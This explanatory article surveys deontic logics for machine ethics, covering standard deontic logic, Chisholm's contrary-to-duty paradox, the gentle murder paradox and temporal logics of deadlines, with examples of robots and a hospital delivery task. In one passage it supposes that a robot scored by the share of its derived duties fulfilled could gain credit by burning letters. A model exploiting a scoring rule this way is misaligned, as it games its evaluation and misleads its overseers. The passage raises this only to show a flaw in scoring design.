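# Deontic logics for machine ethics and the ordering of obligations in time

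## What does it mean to give a machine explicit moral rules in a deontic logic?

Deontic logic is the part of formal logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. In machine ethics, the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, some researchers use it to write rules for what a machine must, may and must not do. A program then reasons from those rules or checks the machine's behaviour against them. Many duties also have a deadline or a required order, such as submitting a report by Friday or obtaining a patient's consent before an examination. The best-known deontic logic cannot express these, so logicians have combined it with logics of time in several competing ways.

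In this literature, a norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids something and that an agent can violate. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) uses the rule that a self-driving car should stop at the stop sign to show what goes wrong when a norm is written in an alethic logic, the ordinary logic of necessity and possibility. In such a logic, "necessarily p", written □p, is true when p holds in every possible world, that is, in every complete way things might go. If p is "the car stops at the stop sign", then □p means that there is no possible world in which the car drives through. But brakes can fail, and stopping is sometimes unsafe. If a car does drive through, □p was false all along, whereas the rule still holds and the car has violated it.

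Norms are also separate from the machine's purpose, which Shea-Blymyer calls its mission. The car's mission is to drive from one city to another, and the norms constrain how it does so.

### Top-down and bottom-up machine ethics

Writing down rules is one of two broad ways to make a machine behave morally. *Machine morality* (Wallach, Allen and Smit, 2008) distinguishes top-down approaches, which impose an ethical theory on the machine, from bottom-up approaches, which build a system toward a goal or standard that need not be stated in theoretical terms. Wallach (2007) traced bottom-up approaches to evolutionary theory, developmental psychology and theories of learning, and included the engineering practice of tuning a system until it does what its builders want.

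The top-down approach had known difficulties from the start. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) noted that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or no action at all, and that some may be impossible to compute because an act's consequences continue without limit. An engineer could instead treat ethics as another set of constraints on a program. These could be as specific as a speed limit or as abstract as a ban on harming people. Hard constraints could never be broken, while soft ones could yield somewhat to other goals. Allen, Wallach and Smit expected this approach to produce a "bounded morality", meaning inoffensive behaviour in the situations the designers had foreseen.

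Bottom-up systems have the opposite problem. A car can learn traffic law from examples of driving, but Shea-Blymyer notes that its designers have no direct way to enforce a particular norm, no principled way to translate a sentence of the highway code into the training procedure, and no clear method for working out how the learned norms interact or how new training data would change them. When the rules are written in a logic, designers can deduce a norm's consequences. In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed the strictest form of this approach, in which a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof, in a deontic logic chosen by humans, that the action is permissible.

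The same division is now also used for language models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) classes Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million human moral judgments, as bottom-up, and describes top-down methods as explicit rules that often struggle in complex situations. That may be true, but the paper's two top-down examples, CIVICS and ALI-Agent, are weak evidence about what a written code can achieve, because the paper itself describes them as tools for testing how models handle moral questions. It also includes a hybrid category, for methods that balance learned norms against guiding principles.

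A deontic logic is better thought of as a notation with rules of inference, which can express more than one ethical theory, than as a theory itself. Its name makes it easy to confuse with deontological ethics, the family of theories that puts duties ahead of consequences. Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, list deontic logic with utilitarianism and virtue ethics as one of the philosophical theories that designers implement. The logic at the centre of Shea-Blymyer's survey is utilitarian. Every possible future has a numerical value, and an agent ought to bring about whatever all its best actions guarantee. In one worked example, an agent has two actions, one leading only to futures worth 10 and the other to futures worth between 3 and 9, so it ought to ensure whatever the 10-point action guarantees. A duty-based code could use the same word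 "ought" but take its obligations from a list of commandments.

### From von Wright to standard deontic logic

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded the modern subject with a paper of 1951. Its central analogy is much older. According to Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, 14th-century philosophers already treated obligation as a kind of necessity and permission as a kind of possibility, and they used the definitions that are still in place. With O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that" and F for "it is forbidden that":

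- Pp means ¬O¬p: p is permitted when its negation is not obligatory.
- Fp means O¬p: p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory.

Von Wright began by asking what sort of thing is obligatory or permitted. He answered "acts", as Goranko (2020) recalls in *How deontic logic ought to be*. In his logic, letters stand for kinds of act, and permission is the basic concept. Doing A or B is permitted exactly when A is permitted or B is. For any act, either the act or its omission is permitted. He declined to make it a truth of logic that "A or not A" is obligatory, since a code might contain no obligations.

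Two changes turned von Wright's 1951 system into standard deontic logic (SDL). First, logicians attached O and P to whole sentences instead of names of acts, which allowed mixed formulas such as p → Oq. The full stop-sign rule, "if there is a stop sign, the car ought to stop", needs such a formula because "there is a stop sign" does not name an act, so the 1951 system could not express it. Second, they accepted that every theorem is obligatory, which von Wright had been unwilling to do. Hilpinen and McNamara report that many found this difference too small to matter, because it rules out only empty codes, in which everything is permitted and nothing is required.

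SDL then consists of ordinary propositional logic with two axioms and one rule:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, Op is a theorem.

Under axiom K, if an implication and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if the car ought to stop, and it ought to be that if the car stops, its brake lights come on, then the brake lights ought to come on. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations, so if the car ought to stop, it is not also the case that it ought not to stop. The system is also called KD, after these two axioms.

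Together, K and necessitation imply that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives Op → Oq. Stephen Langton, who died in 1228, had a counterexample to a parallel principle about willing, and it carries over to duty. If a man visits his sick father, the father is sick. The man ought to visit his sick father, but it hardly follows that the father ought to be sick.

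### What the formulas mean

In SDL, each world has its own set of ideal worlds, where everything is as it should be. Op is true at a world when p holds in every world in that set. A model with three worlds is enough to show how this works.

| World | Does the car stop? | Are its headlights on? | Ideal worlds relative to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | no | yes | w2, w3 |
| w2 | yes | yes | w2, w3 |
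| w3 | yes | no | w2, w3 |

Let w1 be the actual world. The car stops in both ideal worlds, w2 and w3, so O(stop) is true at w1. The car does not stop at w1, so it has broken a duty that is in force, and this involves no contradiction. The headlights are on in one ideal world and off in the other, so having them on and having them off are both permitted, and neither is obligatory.

This result depends on w1 not being one of its own ideal worlds. With necessity, by contrast, the actual world always counts as possible, so □(stop) is false at w1. Shea-Blymyer's survey mistakenly labels SDL an S5 logic. S5, a standard logic of necessity, contains the principle that whatever is necessary is true. With O in place of □, that principle would mean that every duty is fulfilled, which would bring back the stop-sign problem.

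Axiom D corresponds to the condition that every world has at least one ideal world listed in the last column. If w1 had none, every sentence would be trivially true in all of its ideal worlds, so the car would have both a duty to stop and a duty not to stop.

One way to define the ideal worlds is to rank all worlds from better to worse and take the best, assuming there always is a best. Hilpinen and McNamara note that this resembles utilitarianism and that SDL uses only the top of the ranking. The lower ranks matter for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply because another obligation has been violated, since these depend on which of the remaining, less-than-ideal worlds is best.

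Necessity can still be used to define obligation. Leibniz defined the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do, and in the 1950s Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently built formal versions of this idea. In Anderson's version, a special proposition V means that someone has violated the requirements of law or morality, and Op becomes □(¬p → V), meaning that, necessarily, if the car does not stop, there is a violation. The car can still drive through, but then V is true. If it is always possible to avoid V, this definition yields all of SDL.

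A more basic worry is whether Op can be true at all, since a command such as "Stop!" is neither true nor false, and logic is about what follows from truths. The usual reply, which *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) calls the mainstream approach, separates norms from statements about norms. An official who tells a visitor "you may enter freely" creates a permission, while a passer-by who uses the same words reports one, and the report can be true or false. On this reading, a machine that derives O(stop) has derived a fact about what its rules require, which does not guarantee that the rules are good.

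Hilpinen and McNamara judge that most researchers reject at least one of SDL's theorems on some common reading of O. SDL is now standard only in the sense that everybody knows it and compares other systems with it.

### Agents, actions and time

One complaint about SDL is that it contains no agents. In an example from Hilpinen and McNamara, it can be true that someone ought to rescue the cat Gussie from the shelter even though no particular person has the duty. The designer of a rescue robot would want to know whether the duty falls on the robot. SDL also contains no actions. It treats "the car stops" as the same kind of sentence as "it rains", and the formula is the same whether the car brakes or hits a wall. One can put only sentences about actions after O and read the result as what someone ought to do, but the logic itself doesn't distinguish these sentences from others. Later systems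 either give actions their own names or add an operator for "the agent sees to it that".

Time is also missing, but a separate branch of logic deals with it. Arthur Prior added operators for past and future to logic in the 1950s, and the computer scientist Amir Pnueli later devised linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers use to state what a program must do over its whole run. LTL describes a single timeline, divided into moments. Suppose that at moment 0 the car is rolling toward the line while a cyclist crosses the road. The car stands still at moments 1, 2 and 3. The cyclist is gone by moment 3, and the road stays clear from then on. At moment 4 the car drives off and does not stop again.

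- "Next stopped" is true at moment 0, because the car is standing at moment 1.
- "Eventually clear" is true at moment 0, because the road is clear at some moment from there on.
- "Always clear" is false at moment 0 and true at moment 3.
- "Stopped until clear" is true at moment 1: the road becomes clear at moment 3, and the car is standing at every moment from 1 up to then. Had the cyclist never left, the formula would be false however long the car waited.

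A single timeline can't represent what the car might have done instead. In 1958 the logician Saul Kripke wrote to Prior questioning the assumption that time is a line, and Prior later developed theories of branching time, in which moments form a tree whose branches are possible futures. At moment 0, the car brakes on one branch and drives through on another, so "on some branch, eventually stopped" is true and "on every branch, eventually stopped" is false. CTL, a standard logic for such trees, attaches "on every branch" or "on some branch" to each temporal operator. The tree represents only what can happen. To express an obligation, the logic must also mark some branches as the ones where things go as they should.

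When a logic combines O with temporal operators, their order matters. Broersen and colleagues distinguish an obligation's validity time, when it is in force, from its reference time, the time it is about. A patient with a dentist's appointment tomorrow is obliged today to attend tomorrow, so the validity time is today and the reference time is tomorrow. If each moment is a day, this obligation is written O(next attend). Swapping the operators gives next O(attend), which means the patient will be obliged tomorrow to attend that day. If the dentist cancels tonight, O(next attend) was true today but next O(attend) was false, because tomorrow the patient will have no obligation to attend.

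The same swap distinguishes being obliged to be always polite, O(always polite), from being always obliged to be polite, always O(polite). Suppose that on Monday a hotel manager orders the receptionist to be polite all week, and on Wednesday evening withdraws the order. On Monday O(always polite) is true, but always O(polite) is false, because the receptionist has no duty on Thursday. If the manager instead gives a fresh order every morning, for that day only, always O(polite) is true, but O(always polite) is false on Monday, because no order yet covers Thursday. The formulas also differ after a lapse. One rude remark on Tuesday permanently violates O(always polite), because later courtesy can't make the whole week polite. Under always O(polite), the receptionist has failed in Tuesday's duty but still has Wednesday's to keep. If a programmer chose O(always polite) by mistake, the machine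 could have no obligation left to comply with after its first rude remark.

Broersen and colleagues observe that most deontic formalisms have no temporal operators. Dennis and Perea del Olmo encountered this limitation in a medical case. Their program reasons with rules and exceptions and has an "ought" operator, but it has no representation of time. From the facts about an 88-year-old patient with anaemia and possible stomach bleeding, it derived, among other conclusions, that the doctor ought to obtain consent and ought to examine the patient. The output did not put consent before the examination or make the duty to examine depend on the patient's answer.

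## What should a machine conclude when a duty has already been broken?

SDL can describe a car that ought to stop and doesn't, but it has difficulty when the rules also cover what should happen after a violation. Many ordinary rules do this. For example, anyone who returns a library book late must pay a fine, and anyone who hurts a friend should apologise. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard example of such contrary-to-duty obligations in 1963. Hilpinen and McNamara call it perhaps the most important puzzle in 20th-century deontic logic, and it led logicians to develop systems quite unlike SDL.

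### Chisholm's paradox

The example consists of a duty, two rules and a fact:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming (the telling rule).
- If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming (the silence rule).
- Jones does not go.

All four sentences can be true together, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The most direct translation into SDL keeps the English word order, so that O stands in front of the whole telling rule but only in front of the second half of the silence rule. A contradiction follows in a few steps:

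1. O(help), the duty.
2. O(help → tell), the telling rule.
3. ¬help → O(¬tell), the silence rule.
4. ¬help, the fact.
5. O(help) → O(tell), from line 2 by axiom K.
6. O(tell), from lines 1 and 5.
7. O(¬tell), from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O(¬tell), from line 6 by axiom D, which contradicts line 7.

This would be a serious fault in a robot that, as Bringsjord and colleagues proposed, acts only when it can prove that the action is permissible. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so once someone had broken a duty of this kind, the robot's theorem prover could prove that any action was permitted.

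Giving up axiom D does not help much. Lines 6 and 7 would then both stand, and since Jones cannot both tell and not tell, no world would be ideal, so everything would be both obligatory and forbidden. The original sentences also do not suggest a moral dilemma, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out for a similar story.

Another way out is to move the O. Each rule can have it in front or inside, which gives four combinations.

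| Telling rule | Silence rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(help → tell) | ¬help → O(¬tell) | The sentences contradict one another |
| O(help → tell) | O(¬help → ¬tell) | The silence rule follows from the duty to help |
| help → O(tell) | ¬help → O(¬tell) | The telling rule follows from the fact that Jones stays at home |
| help → O(tell) | O(¬help → ¬tell) | Both rules follow from other sentences |

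The last three are consistent, but they contain rules that add nothing to the other premises. If O(help) is true, Jones helps in every ideal world, so any conditional that begins "if Jones does not help" is trivially true in all of them. SDL therefore derives both O(¬help → ¬tell) and O(¬help → tell) from the duty to help. Likewise, help → O(tell) and help → O(¬tell) are both true merely because Jones does not help.

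Van der Torre (1997), in *Reasoning about Obligations*, cites a critic who thought that requiring the four sentences to be independent begs the question, and notes that a stricter "if", meaning "necessarily, if", stops the telling rule from following from the fact. Van der Torre's own complaint is about inference. A duty to tell always follows from the duty to help under O(help → tell) and never does under help → O(tell), but it seems that it should sometimes follow.

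### Ranking the worlds that are less than ideal

Jones helps in every ideal world, so a logic has to use the lower-ranked worlds that SDL ignores to express the silence rule. *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems Volume 2* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to Danielsson in 1968 and Bengt Hansson in 1969. Hansson wanted an obligation "to make the best out of the sad circumstances".

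These logics add a two-place operator for conditional obligation. O(p/q) means that p is obligatory given q, and it is true when p holds in all of the best worlds where q holds. An unconditional obligation Op is the special case in which q is trivially true, so p must hold in all of the best worlds overall. A suitable ranking for Jones has four worlds.

| Rank | Does Jones help? | Does he tell them he is coming? |
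|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

Jones helps in the best world, so O(help) is true. He tells in the best world where he helps, so O(tell/help) is true. Among the worlds where he stays at home, the best is the one where he keeps quiet, so O(¬tell/¬help) is also true. If the actual world is the third, all four of Chisholm's sentences hold. They are also independent. For example, swapping ranks 3 and 4 makes only the silence rule false. In *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, a paper on artificial agents, Claßen and Delgrande likewise say that it is worse to announce a visit and stay at home than to stay at home without announcing one.

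A program that uses such a logic has to determine separately whether a duty has been violated and what should be done now. O(help) together with ¬help shows that Jones has violated a duty, and O(¬tell/¬help) shows that he should not tell. The program would never detect a violation if it put every known fact after the slash and checked only what is obligatory given all of them. The best worlds in which Jones stays at home are still worlds in which he stays at home, so O(¬help/¬help) is true and O(help/¬help) is false.

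The word "best" is also ambiguous when some worlds cannot be compared. Gabbay and colleagues' handbook distinguishes an optimal world, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal world, which has no better alternative. Suppose a rescue robot can save only one of two people, and the ranking does not compare the two outcomes but places both above saving nobody. Both outcomes are then maximal, so if "best" means maximal, the robot ought to save one person or the other. Neither is optimal, and without optimal worlds the definition needs an extra clause to keep everything from becoming obligatory.

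### When does a conditional duty become an actual one?

Conditional obligations are of little use to a machine unless it can sometimes drop the condition and conclude that it ought to do something. There are two candidate rules for this:

- Factual detachment: from q and O(p/q), infer Op.
- Deontic detachment: from Oq and O(p/q), infer Op.

Factual detachment implies that Jones ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming, because he is not going. Deontic detachment implies that he ought to tell them, because he ought to go. Accepting both without restriction brings back the conflict, so logicians tended to divide into two camps.

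Defenders of factual detachment reply that the rule about telling the neighbours was meant only for the case in which Jones does his duty. If he isn't going, telling them that he is makes a bad situation worse. Hilpinen and McNamara give an example against factual detachment. Jones is going to kill his rich aunt for the inheritance, although he could refrain, and his only options for killing her are to strangle her or shoot her with a hunting rifle. Perhaps if he kills her, he ought to shoot her. By factual detachment, Jones then has an actual obligation to shoot his aunt. It is hard to accept that someone has a duty to do a slightly less terrible thing merely because they are going to do a terrible one.

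The ranking semantics supports deontic detachment. If q holds in all of the best worlds, those worlds are also the best q-worlds, so any p that is obligatory given q holds in them too. It does not support factual detachment, since the overall best world stays the same whichever world Jones is actually in. This fits the aunt case well but leaves the practical problem unsolved, because a machine that knows q is true still can't conclude that it ought to do p.

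A common compromise allows factual detachment only when q is settled, meaning that the agent can no longer change it. While Jones can still go, he ought to go and to say that he is coming. Once it is too late to go, he ought not to say that he is coming. This seems the most useful rule for a machine, but it depends heavily on what the designer counts as settled. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a logic with an ideal "ought" and an actual "ought", the second of which takes account of what the agent has decided to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can't escape an obligation just by deciding not to fulfil it, since they can change their minds. Likewise, a planning program that treated its own plan to skip a task as settled would drop the duty to do the task and keep only the duty to make amends.

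### Does time solve the problem?

The puzzle might arise only because Chisholm's sentences have no dates, since what is settled changes as time passes. Shea-Blymyer discusses a version with dates. As of Monday, you ought to help a friend on Tuesday. If you help, you ought not to apologise on Wednesday, and if you don't help, you ought to apologise then. You will not help.

Without the dates, SDL derives the same contradiction as before. Leaving out the rule against needless apologies makes the sentences consistent, but SDL still derives O(apologise) from ¬help and ¬help → O(apologise). SDL also lets us join two obligations into one, so O(help) and O(apologise) give O(help and apologise). This means that in every ideal world you help your friend and also apologise for not helping. Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, called this the "pragmatic oddity". Dropping axiom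 D does not remove it, because the derivation does not use that axiom.

Attaching dates to the duties removes the conflict between the duty to help and the duty to apologise. On Monday you can still help, and the best future is one in which you help on Tuesday and make no apology on Wednesday. Although it is true on Monday that you will not help, this is not yet settled, so you have no duty to apologise. By Wednesday it is settled that you did not help, and in the best of the remaining futures you apologise. The duty to help has lapsed because nobody can act in the past, so you never have both duties on the same day. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logic that works this way, with conditional obligations and a date attached to each obligation and event.

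The violation remains even after the duty lapses. Van der Torre takes up the philosopher Richmond Thomason's distinction between deliberation, in which someone decides what to do now, and judgement, in which someone assesses what an agent did. On Wednesday, deliberation covers only the futures still open, so it yields a duty to apologise. Judgement also takes in the choices you had earlier, and by that standard you should have helped. If operators want to hold a machine to account, it would need to keep a record of the earlier duty even though that duty no longer guides its actions.

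The temporal solution works when the violation is over before the new duty begins, which is not the case in Chisholm's own example. Claßen and Delgrande note that Jones should tell his neighbours before he goes to help, so he has to decide whether to tell them while he can still go. If a logic derives duties only from settled facts, it implies that he ought to tell them and go, even if he is going to stay at home. Adding dates does not settle whether that conclusion is right, which is the same dispute about detachment as before. Claßen and Delgrande deal with such cases by letting a rule's condition refer to an action that the agent has committed itself to carrying out later. This fits how people plan, but it is open to the objection that a decision should not cancel a duty.

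In other cases there is no gap in time at all. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, use a set of regulations for holiday cottages:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be a white fence.

Suppose there is a fence. In SDL, factual detachment gives a duty to have a white fence. A white fence is a fence, so there is also a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban. Both regulations apply for as long as the fence stands, so assigning the duties to different times doesn't resolve the contradiction. The ban hasn't lapsed, unlike the duty to help, which had lapsed by Wednesday. The owner can still take the fence down tomorrow, and the ban covers tomorrow too.

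A ranking handles the case without dates: no fence is best, a white fence is next, and a fence of any other colour is worst. Shea-Blymyer reaches a similar result by ranking possible futures in a logic of agency. An owner with a white fence complies with the colour rule but still violates the ban. As long as the fence can be taken down, the owner ought to do so, and painting it white is only second best.

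Prakken and Sergot then add an exception that allows a fence if the cottage is by the sea. An owner by the sea who puts one up has not violated the ban, because the exception overrides it. An inland owner with a white fence has violated it and must still pay any fine. Some logics avoid contradictions by letting one rule override another. If the rule about white fences overrode the ban in this way, the logic would no longer classify the inland owner's fence as a violation. Programs that resolve conflicts by giving rules priorities therefore need a separate way to record violations.

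The pragmatic oddity can also appear without dates. In an example from Hilpinen and McNamara, there ought to be no hurricane. If there is none, the shutters ought not to be closed, and if there is one, they ought to be closed. When there is a hurricane, factual detachment produces a duty to have the shutters closed. Joining this to the first obligation makes it obligatory that there be no hurricane and that the shutters be closed, a combination that the rule for when there is no hurricane was meant to exclude. The example involves no agent and no action, so it also counts against attempts to solve the problem by separating actions from circumstances. *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, by Governatori and Rotolo, instead presents a logic that joins two obligations only if neither depends on the violation of the other. The duty to close the shutters depends on there being a hurricane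 when there ought not to be one, so the two obligations stay separate. The same restriction separates the duty to help a friend from the duty to apologise for not helping.

### Gentle murder and the burned letter

James Forrester's gentle murder paradox of 1984 is an even harder test, because the contrary-to-duty rule regulates the same act that violates the duty. The premises are that Smith ought not to kill Jones, that if Smith kills Jones, he ought to kill him gently, and that Smith kills Jones. Factual detachment gives O(kill gently). Killing gently entails killing, so SDL also derives O(kill), which contradicts O(¬kill). Assigning the obligations different times does not resolve the conflict, because the killing and the gentleness happen at the same moment. With conditional obligations, the ban on killing and O(kill gently/kill) are consistent, because evaluating the second involves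 comparing only worlds in which Smith kills.

One could block the derivation by giving up the principle that whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. Ross's paradox had already cast doubt on this principle in 1941. If you ought to mail a letter, then according to SDL you ought to mail it or burn it, because mailing it entails mailing or burning it. Someone who burned the letter could then claim to have at least fulfilled the duty to mail it or burn it.

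Many logicians think it is harmless to derive a duty to mail a letter or burn it from a duty to mail it. The original duty is still in force, and burning the letter violates it. Van der Torre reports the explanation that people normally make the strongest statement they can, so "mail it or burn it" misleads the listener even if it is true. This seems right about conversation, but a program that scored a robot by the share of its duties it fulfilled would still go wrong if it counted derived duties, because the robot could gain credit by burning letters. The program should count only the duties that the designers wrote down.

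The logician Lennart Åqvist gives an example that works like Langton's case of the sick father but is harder to dismiss. A bank guard ought to know that the bank is being robbed. Whatever someone knows is true, so it follows that the bank ought to be robbed. It helps to treat the duty as conditional, so that if there is a robbery, the guard ought to know about it.

Prakken and Sergot would keep the principle, at least in a restricted form. Someone who is told not to kill must be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling. Machines would need this kind of inference all the time, because designers write general prohibitions but robots choose between specific actions.

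Ranking worlds is therefore the better answer to the gentle murder, but it has a drawback. Suppose a delivery robot ought not to drive in the cycle lane and ought not to block wheelchair ramps, and it is already in the cycle lane. One would expect that it still ought not to block a ramp, but the ranking does not guarantee this. O(¬block) is true because the robot blocks no ramp in the best worlds, but in those worlds it never entered the lane. The ranking does not specify whether the robot blocks a ramp in the best of the worlds where it did. Prakken and Sergot give another example, in which a code forbids killing and forbids offering people cigarettes, but also says that anyone who kills should first offer the victim a cigarette. The code is consistent if the last rule concerns only worlds that are already bad, but inconsistent if a rule for killers should still respect a ban that has nothing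 to do with killing. Prakken and Sergot wanted to rank non-ideal worlds by how closely they measure up to the ideal ones, and concluded that the standard tools for defining such models could not do it.

Van der Torre shows that an obvious repair, letting any obligation carry over to a new condition whenever the agent can still fulfil it there, revives the gentle murder paradox. Smith ought not to kill, so he ought not to kill gently. Once he is killing, he can still avoid killing gently by killing brutally. The obligation therefore carries over, and given that Smith kills, he ought not to kill gently.

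Van der Torre's solution is to fix the order of the two steps, so that a reasoner may carry an obligation over to a new condition before drawing out its consequences, but not after. The ban on killing can't carry over to the case where Smith kills, because he can no longer comply with it there, so the unwanted conclusion doesn't arise. The robot's duty not to block ramps does carry over to the cycle lane, so the robot can then infer that it ought not to block the ramp in front of it.

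## How can a logic say that something must be done before a deadline?

Logicians first represented the timing of obligations by adding the obligation operator O to tense logic, the logic of past and future that Prior began. Richmond Thomason presented such a system at a conference in 1970 and published a revised version as *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic* (1981). In his system, some of the futures still open at each moment count as acceptable, and Op is true at that moment when p is true in all the acceptable ones. Lennart Åqvist and Jaap Hoepelman published a "tree" system in the same volume. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues cite both as logics that deal with the difference between an obligation's validity time and its reference time.

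In a logic of this kind, the formula O(eventually return) is too weak to express the duty to return a library book. Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, gives the example of a duty to stop smoking. Nobody can violate O(eventually stop smoking), because a smoker can always claim that they will stop later. Since a norm is supposed to be something an agent can violate, Broersen concludes that a duty to achieve something needs a deadline.

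Broersen discusses the objection that someone who burns the library book has surely violated the duty to return it some day, even without a due date. Broersen replies that no comparable act could make it impossible to stop smoking. It would also be strange to read the library's rule as requiring borrowers only to keep the book's return possible. The reply seems right for timelines that go on forever. But if the timeline is finite, as in a program that runs for a fixed number of steps, its last moment is a deadline for every such duty.

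### Acting at once, by a deadline or until a deadline

Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, distinguish punctual obligations, which an agent must fulfil as soon as they arise, from two kinds that last. An achievement obligation requires something at least once before a deadline, while a maintenance obligation requires it continuously until the deadline. Suppose a care robot's duties begin at moment 1 and any deadline falls at moment 5.

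| Duty | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Moment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual: answer the alarm | answers: fulfilled | | | | |
| Punctual, broken | silent: violated | answers too late | | | |
| Achievement: bring the medicine | not yet | not yet | brings it: fulfilled | | |
| Achievement, broken | not yet | not yet | not yet | not yet | still not: violated |
| Maintenance: keep the door locked | locked | locked | locked | locked | locked: fulfilled |
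| Maintenance, broken | locked | locked | open: violated | locked | locked |

The robot can fulfil its duty to bring the medicine before moment 5, but it cannot violate that duty until then. It can violate its duty to keep the door locked at any moment, and it can be sure it has complied only at the end. A monitoring program that confused the two kinds of duty would either report a violation at moment 1 because the medicine had not yet arrived, or overlook that the door had been open because the robot locked it again.

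Broersen shows that a duty to maintain a condition until an event occurs can be defined as a duty that the event occur before the condition fails. For example, "keep the door locked until the nurse arrives" becomes "the nurse must arrive before the door is unlocked". The second sentence sounds like an order to the nurse, but the same futures violate both duties, namely those in which the door is unlocked before the nurse arrives.

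Dignum and Kuiper (1997), in *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines*, also wanted to express duties to act periodically or as soon as possible. Their logic was meant for software agents that constantly check an agenda to decide what to do next. It divides time into separate moments. In a second paper, *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic* (1998), they found that the same definitions do not work when time is continuous. "At once" would presumably cause trouble because there is another instant between any two, so there is no next moment.

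### What happens after the deadline

A student who misses a conference's submission deadline has no reason to submit the paper afterwards, but a customer who misses an invoice's due date still has to pay. In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) observe that the usual formulas, which put an "until" inside the obligation, do not distinguish such cases. The formulas determine when a violation occurs, but not what the agent ought to do next.

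Their solution is to give each deadline a small group of rules. Most of these are defeasible rules, which hold by default and give way to exceptions or stronger rules. For an invoice payable within 30 days, there are three:

- When an invoice arrives, the customer is obliged to pay from that day on, with no end date.
- When the customer pays, the obligation ends the next day.
- If the obligation is still in force 31 days after the invoice arrived, there is a violation.

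Suppose the invoice arrives on day 0. If the customer pays on day 20, the obligation ends on day 21, so there is no violation on day 31. If the customer never pays, there is a violation on day 31 and the obligation to pay continues. A fourth rule can add a sanction, such as an obligation to pay a fine from day 31 on. The fine may need its own deadline and sanction, which leads to what Governatori and colleagues call a cascade of obligations.

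A wedding cake needs a different first rule, under which the obligation lasts only from the order until the wedding. If the couple order a cake on day 0 for a wedding on day 12 and it doesn't arrive, the baker violates the obligation on day 12. From day 13 the couple no longer have to pay, but the baker no longer has to deliver the cake, because nobody can use it.

Governatori and colleagues classify deadlines by whether they concern an obligation or a permission, whether something must be achieved or maintained, whether there is an explicit sanction, and whether the obligation persists after the deadline. They accept nine of the 16 possible combinations.

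| Kind | Sanction? | Persists after the deadline? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement obligation | yes | yes | Pay within 30 days or owe a fine as well |
| Achievement obligation | yes | no | Deliver the wedding cake before the party or lose the payment |
| Achievement obligation | no | yes | Pay within 30 days, with no fine for lateness |
| Achievement obligation | no | no | Dinner guests must arrive before dinner |
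| Maintenance obligation | yes | no | Keep a positive balance for 30 days or have the account blocked |
| Maintenance obligation | no | no | Keep a positive balance for 30 days |
| Achievement permission | no | no | A customer may return a product within 30 days |
| Maintenance permission | yes | no | A customer may be overdrawn for 30 days, then owes 10% interest |
| Maintenance permission | no | no | A customer may be overdrawn for 30 days |

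They reject the other seven partly because maintenance obligations and permissions end at the deadline by definition. It also makes no sense to punish a customer for not returning a product. An overdraft is different because the ordinary duty to keep a positive balance returns when the permission runs out, and the customer can violate that duty.

Some deadlines involve no norm. If the last train to Rome leaves at 22:05, a traveller who wants to get to Rome must catch it, but missing it violates no norm. Governatori and colleagues think that many deadlines mix this practical kind of "must" with the deontic kind. A program that assists people should distinguish the two so that it doesn't record a missed train as misconduct.

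The paper also says that it can represent every possible type of deadline in this way, but that holds only for the four features it chose. *Meeting the Deadline*, by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, mentions monthly mortgage payments, where the same duty recurs, and salaries that an employer must pay between the 25th and the end of the month. The table has no place for a repeated duty or an earliest permitted date.

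### Defining a deadline by its violations

Instead of writing separate rules for each deadline, one can define a single operator. Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, did this in CTL, the logic of branching time. They write O(ρ ≤ δ) for the obligation to achieve ρ before δ becomes true, where δ can be a date or an event. The definition uses a violation constant, Viol, which works like Anderson's V and is true exactly when someone is violating a norm:

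O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol))

E means "there is a future in which" and U means "until". Here "until" includes its endpoint, so ρ must be false up to and including the moment of δ. The formula means that there is no future in which δ arrives, ρ has not happened by then, and nobody is in violation.

Suppose a hospital robot must deliver a blood sample to the laboratory before noon. In one future it delivers the sample at 11 o'clock, and in another it delivers nothing. The first future is consistent with the obligation whether or not Viol is true at noon, but the second is consistent with it only if Viol is true then. If there were a third future in which the robot delivered nothing and Viol was false at noon, O(deliver ≤ noon) would be false.

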